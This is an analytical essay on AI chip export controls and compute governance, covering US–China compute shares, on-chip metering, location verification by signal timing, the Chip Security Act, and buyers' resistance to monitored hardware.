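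Under a conditional sale, the buyer gets chips in return for accepting terms, such as location checks or limits on what the chips can run. The buyer will accept terms only if they cost it no more than the chip's advantage over the next-best alternative, which is the gap V − V₀ in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's theory. Suppose a Chinese cloud company would earn 40,000 dollars from an American chip and 25,000 from a Chinese one, after paying for each. It would accept terms that cost it up to 15,000 dollars. If a better Chinese chip raises the second figure to 35,000, that limit falls to 5,000.

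That calculation assumes that the company decides, but with the H200 the Chinese government decided, and it kept most of the chips out even though the American terms were fairly mild. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that selling the H200 would help Chinese AI companies in the short term, but that it did not appear to be changing China's push to make its own chips. Offering chips on conditions therefore gives Washington little leverage over China at present, though it could still work elsewhere.

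Verification means checking that countries keep an agreement they have all chosen to make. It could still cover Chinese-made chips, because China and the United States would both declare their chip factories and admit inspectors. Few Chinese factories can make AI chips, so they would add only a short list of sites for inspectors to watch. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

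Chinese independence makes verification harder in one respect. If China bought all its AI chips from American companies, Washington could check Beijing's declaration against sales records. For chips made by SMIC, Washington would have to rely on inspections and intelligence. But Beijing might be more willing to disclose where its chips are if Washington could not use that information to cut off supplies.

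### Four percent of a very large number

Suppose only the United States and China have AI chips, and the United States has r times as much compute. If China's compute counts as 1, the total is 1 + r. If China makes a share d of its own compute at home, the part of the total outside the American-led suppliers' control is

d / (1 + r)

In Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 under strict enforcement, r is 5 if Chinese production grows fast and 17 if it grows slowly. If we assume d is 0.8, the uncontrolled part is 0.8/6 = 13 percent in the fast case and 0.8/18 = 4 percent in the slow one.

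The 17 is unrelated to David Feith's figure for 2027, which compares single chips and takes no account of how many each country has.

The formula counts a smuggled American chip as controlled. Nvidia can refuse to sell the chip's owner the next model, but neither Nvidia nor the US government can see how the chip is being used. If smuggled chips make up another 10 percent of China's compute, the unseen share of compute rises from 13 to 15 percent in the fast case.

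The share of the world's compute that a scheme covers is a fair measure of denial, because the aim of denial is to be ahead. The same measure can be badly misleading when the aim is to prevent a dangerous training run. A scheme that covers 96 percent of compute would still fail to prevent one if the remaining 4 percent were enough to carry it out. Barnett warns that a large enough number of untracked chips could defeat the scheme even if most AI hardware stays easy to track.

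Suppose the two countries together have the equivalent of 20 million of today's leading chips, a round number chosen for illustration, and a dangerous run needs 100,000 of them. An uncontrolled share of 13 percent is about 2.7 million chips, and 4 percent is about 890,000. Either would be enough for several such runs at once. The uncontrolled share would have to fall below half a percent to leave too few chips for even one run. With d at 0.8, that requires the United States to have about 160 times China's compute.

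China has trained a large model on its own chips despite having relatively little chipmaking capacity. Its factories have perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's capacity, yet Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips with roughly 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the 10²⁵ threshold above which, as Ansari explains, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

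Huawei's target for 2026 would yield about 800,000 accelerators. If each ran as fast as Meituan's chips did, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, in about three weeks. This assumes that somebody could link them all and keep them working, which is a big assumption given how much trouble Meituan had with 50,000.

Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If strict controls left China with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had, those chips could do what the full number could do today after about two years at the slow rate, or in under seven months at the fast rate.

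Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. That seems right, but a temporary chokepoint could still be useful. Governments could do a lot with two years if they had a plan for using them, but would gain little if they hoped the controls would make a plan unnecessary.

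### A closing window

Barnett and Ansari both treat the concentration of chipmaking as something governments can use now and may lose.

Under Barnett's plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, track each new AI chip from the factory, and restrict research that would make smaller runs as dangerous as large ones. People could keep using existing models. Tracking new chips is practical because so few factories make them, and Barnett expects it to stay much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. But if chipmaking spread to many more places, governments would struggle to reverse that.

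Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, so governments may learn where the limit was only after passing it. Barnett therefore wants them to take low-burden steps now, even if they see no reason yet to restrain AI. They would locate existing chips, encourage small buyers to rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them, require location checks in new chips, and keep chipmaking tools out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later.

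The proposal on tools could backfire, since the controls on coating and etching machines seem to have pushed customers towards Chinese toolmakers. Controls on a tool preserve a chokepoint only if substitutes take longer to develop than the oversight needs to last, which may be true of lithography. Steering small buyers towards renting has a similar weakness, since a company that insists on owning its machines would be a likely customer for Huawei once Huawei has chips to spare.

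Ansari worries that the technology for oversight may come too late. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari assessed, the ones ready for use are modest. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long, and power meters can reveal a large cluster. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centres whose owners cooperate.

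A treaty would need more than this. Its inspectors might want a meter on each chip that counts calculations, or cryptographic proof of what a company trained. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to convince a rival government. A meter fit for a treaty would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

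If development had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. A Chinese lithography machine that factories would willingly buy is forecast for the early to middle 2030s, so the meters might arrive just before the concentration ended. But SMIC is already making AI chips on machines it bought from ASML. For those chips, it is too late for foreign suppliers to insist on a meter, and only the Chinese government could require one.

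Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering with the hardware to leave traces that inspectors can find, which is roughly the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. This is easier to engineer than tamper-proof hardware, but it requires letting inspectors in to examine the hardware.

### What a location check does

Location verification is much closer to use than metering is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method that most proposals favour. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip sends back cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply took.

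Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore that received such a reply could rule out the chip being in mainland China. The check doesn't reveal the chip's exact address or the data it is processing.

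A slow reply gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may simply be slow. A good reply doesn't show who is using the chip. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out, a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

Verifying the location of AI chips looks cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that the method could probably run as software on existing types of chip. It estimated that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year.

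CSET compared this approach with alternatives such as video inspections and satellite positioning, and Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all of the team's criteria, which included accuracy and security. The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement and says timed signals have serious limitations.

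Tavenner also gives an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If location checks had led investigators to 1 percent of them, that would be 4,500 chips. At $24,000 each, roughly what Nvidia seems to have charged for its licensed H200s, they would be worth $108 million, about four times what the servers and the update would have cost over the two years.

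So location checks could make denial work better at little expense. They would do less for the kind of restraint Barnett has in mind, since a chip in an approved building could still be used to train a dangerous model. Barnett also wants a stronger version, in which a chip must prove its location to function.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a mild version since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone had diverted them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and timed signals.

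The original bill gave 180 days for this. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year and lets the Commerce Department choose the method, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

The bill would not let the US government switch chips off. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence that would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

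The committee voted 42 to 0 for the bill, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. The White House opposed both measures, Semafor reported in August, although its AI plan of July 2025 had called for exploring location checks. The final text of the defence bill was due in December 2026.

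In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this."

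Foster's claim is plausible, although he wants the bill to pass and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia has said its processors can already gather the necessary data, and researchers have demonstrated the timed signals on H100s. CSIS is more doubtful, partly because the worldwide network of trusted servers does not exist yet and some secure data centres have no outside connection. These gaps in coverage matter less if the purpose is to generate leads than if it is to account for every chip.

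### China's questions about the H20

The industry's bigger fear is that foreign customers won't trust a chip that monitors them. There was some basis for this fear in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or let someone disable them remotely.

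The summons came a few weeks after Washington promised to allow H20 sales again, and about two months after Cotton introduced his bill. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and argued that both would be bad ideas. Neither the bill nor the timed signals would need them, but that may not help Nvidia much, because customers who distrust one kind of hidden feature are likely to suspect others.

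It is hard to say how worried Beijing really was. A security scare would have been convenient if Beijing wanted to reserve customers for Huawei, and it later held back the H200 as well. But Chinese officials had some grounds for concern, because members of Congress were proposing to track exported chips. The episode is good evidence that even a proposal for on-chip monitoring can give a government a reason to turn chips away, though Beijing might have restricted the H20 anyway.

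### Would buyers design the monitoring out?

CSIS expects the same reaction from friendlier countries. It warns that tracking requirements could help suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel present themselves as neutral, even if their chips were no better. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worry about American control through its software. Its other example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency backed in the 1990s and whose keys the US government would have held. European and Asian companies responded by selling alternatives that they promoted as private.

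These examples fairly illustrate how buyers feel, but in each case the buyers had other suppliers. European companies already made both fighters and encryption products.

The ITAR-free satellite has the same limitation as a precedent, though the analogy is close in some ways. A chip that keeps reporting its location would extend American oversight abroad much as the see-through rule did. The burden would again fall on many customers who had no dealings with China. Some would probably ask for untracked chips in their contracts, as European satellite makers asked for ITAR-free parts.

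A cloud company that objects to a tracked Nvidia processor would have a harder time finding a substitute than Alcatel did. Alcatel already knew how to build satellites and had to replace only some of their parts. The cloud company would have to replace the processor itself, and very few firms can design a competitive one.

Designing a leading AI chip costs more than 500 million dollars, according to CSIS. If a European newcomer earned a margin of 10,000 dollars on each chip (an invented figure), it would have to sell 50,000 to break even. It would also need a manufacturer, and the obvious choice is TSMC. Because TSMC depends on American equipment, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to demand the same location checks from the newcomer, so a French or Israeli chip could carry a neutral brand and still be subject to American control.

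China is the only country close to having a supply chain that escapes this, and Huawei could not even meet domestic demand in 2026. Its chips are also worse than American ones. Suppose a cloud company in the Gulf plans to spend $1 billion on American chips, which would do $500 million more worth of work than Chinese chips bought for the same money. If being cut off would cost it the full $1 billion, it will switch only if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 50 percent. In the earlier satellite example, the threshold was 8 percent.

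The result also depends on the kind of mechanism. With a plain location check, Washington could at worst refuse to supply or support the next generation of chips. With Barnett's version, it might be able to stop the chips the company already owns. The possible loss and the company's suspicion would both be much larger, so stronger oversight gives buyers more reason to escape it. If Huawei's chips improved until the American advantage was only 100 million dollars, a 10 percent chance of losing everything would be enough to make the Gulf company stop buying American chips.

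Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that checks would help American companies sell more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and looser ones, which let chips leak to China. If BIS could see where the chips were, it could safely approve more sales.

The history of satellites gives this reply some support, because European manufacturers had less reason to avoid American parts once licences became easier to get in 2014. The reply holds only if Washington loosens some restriction in return. A customer in Malaysia, where most purchases of advanced chips now need a licence, might welcome a location check that replaced the licence, but would have little reason to welcome one in addition to it. CSIS favours a voluntary bargain of this sort, in which companies that agree to verification get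 simpler access to American chips.

On those terms, most buyers outside China would probably accept a simple location check for the next few years, since they have no good alternative. That would not put a check in Chinese-made chips. An agreement with Beijing might, but each government would then have to trust monitoring hardware that the other had built, or find a way to inspect it.
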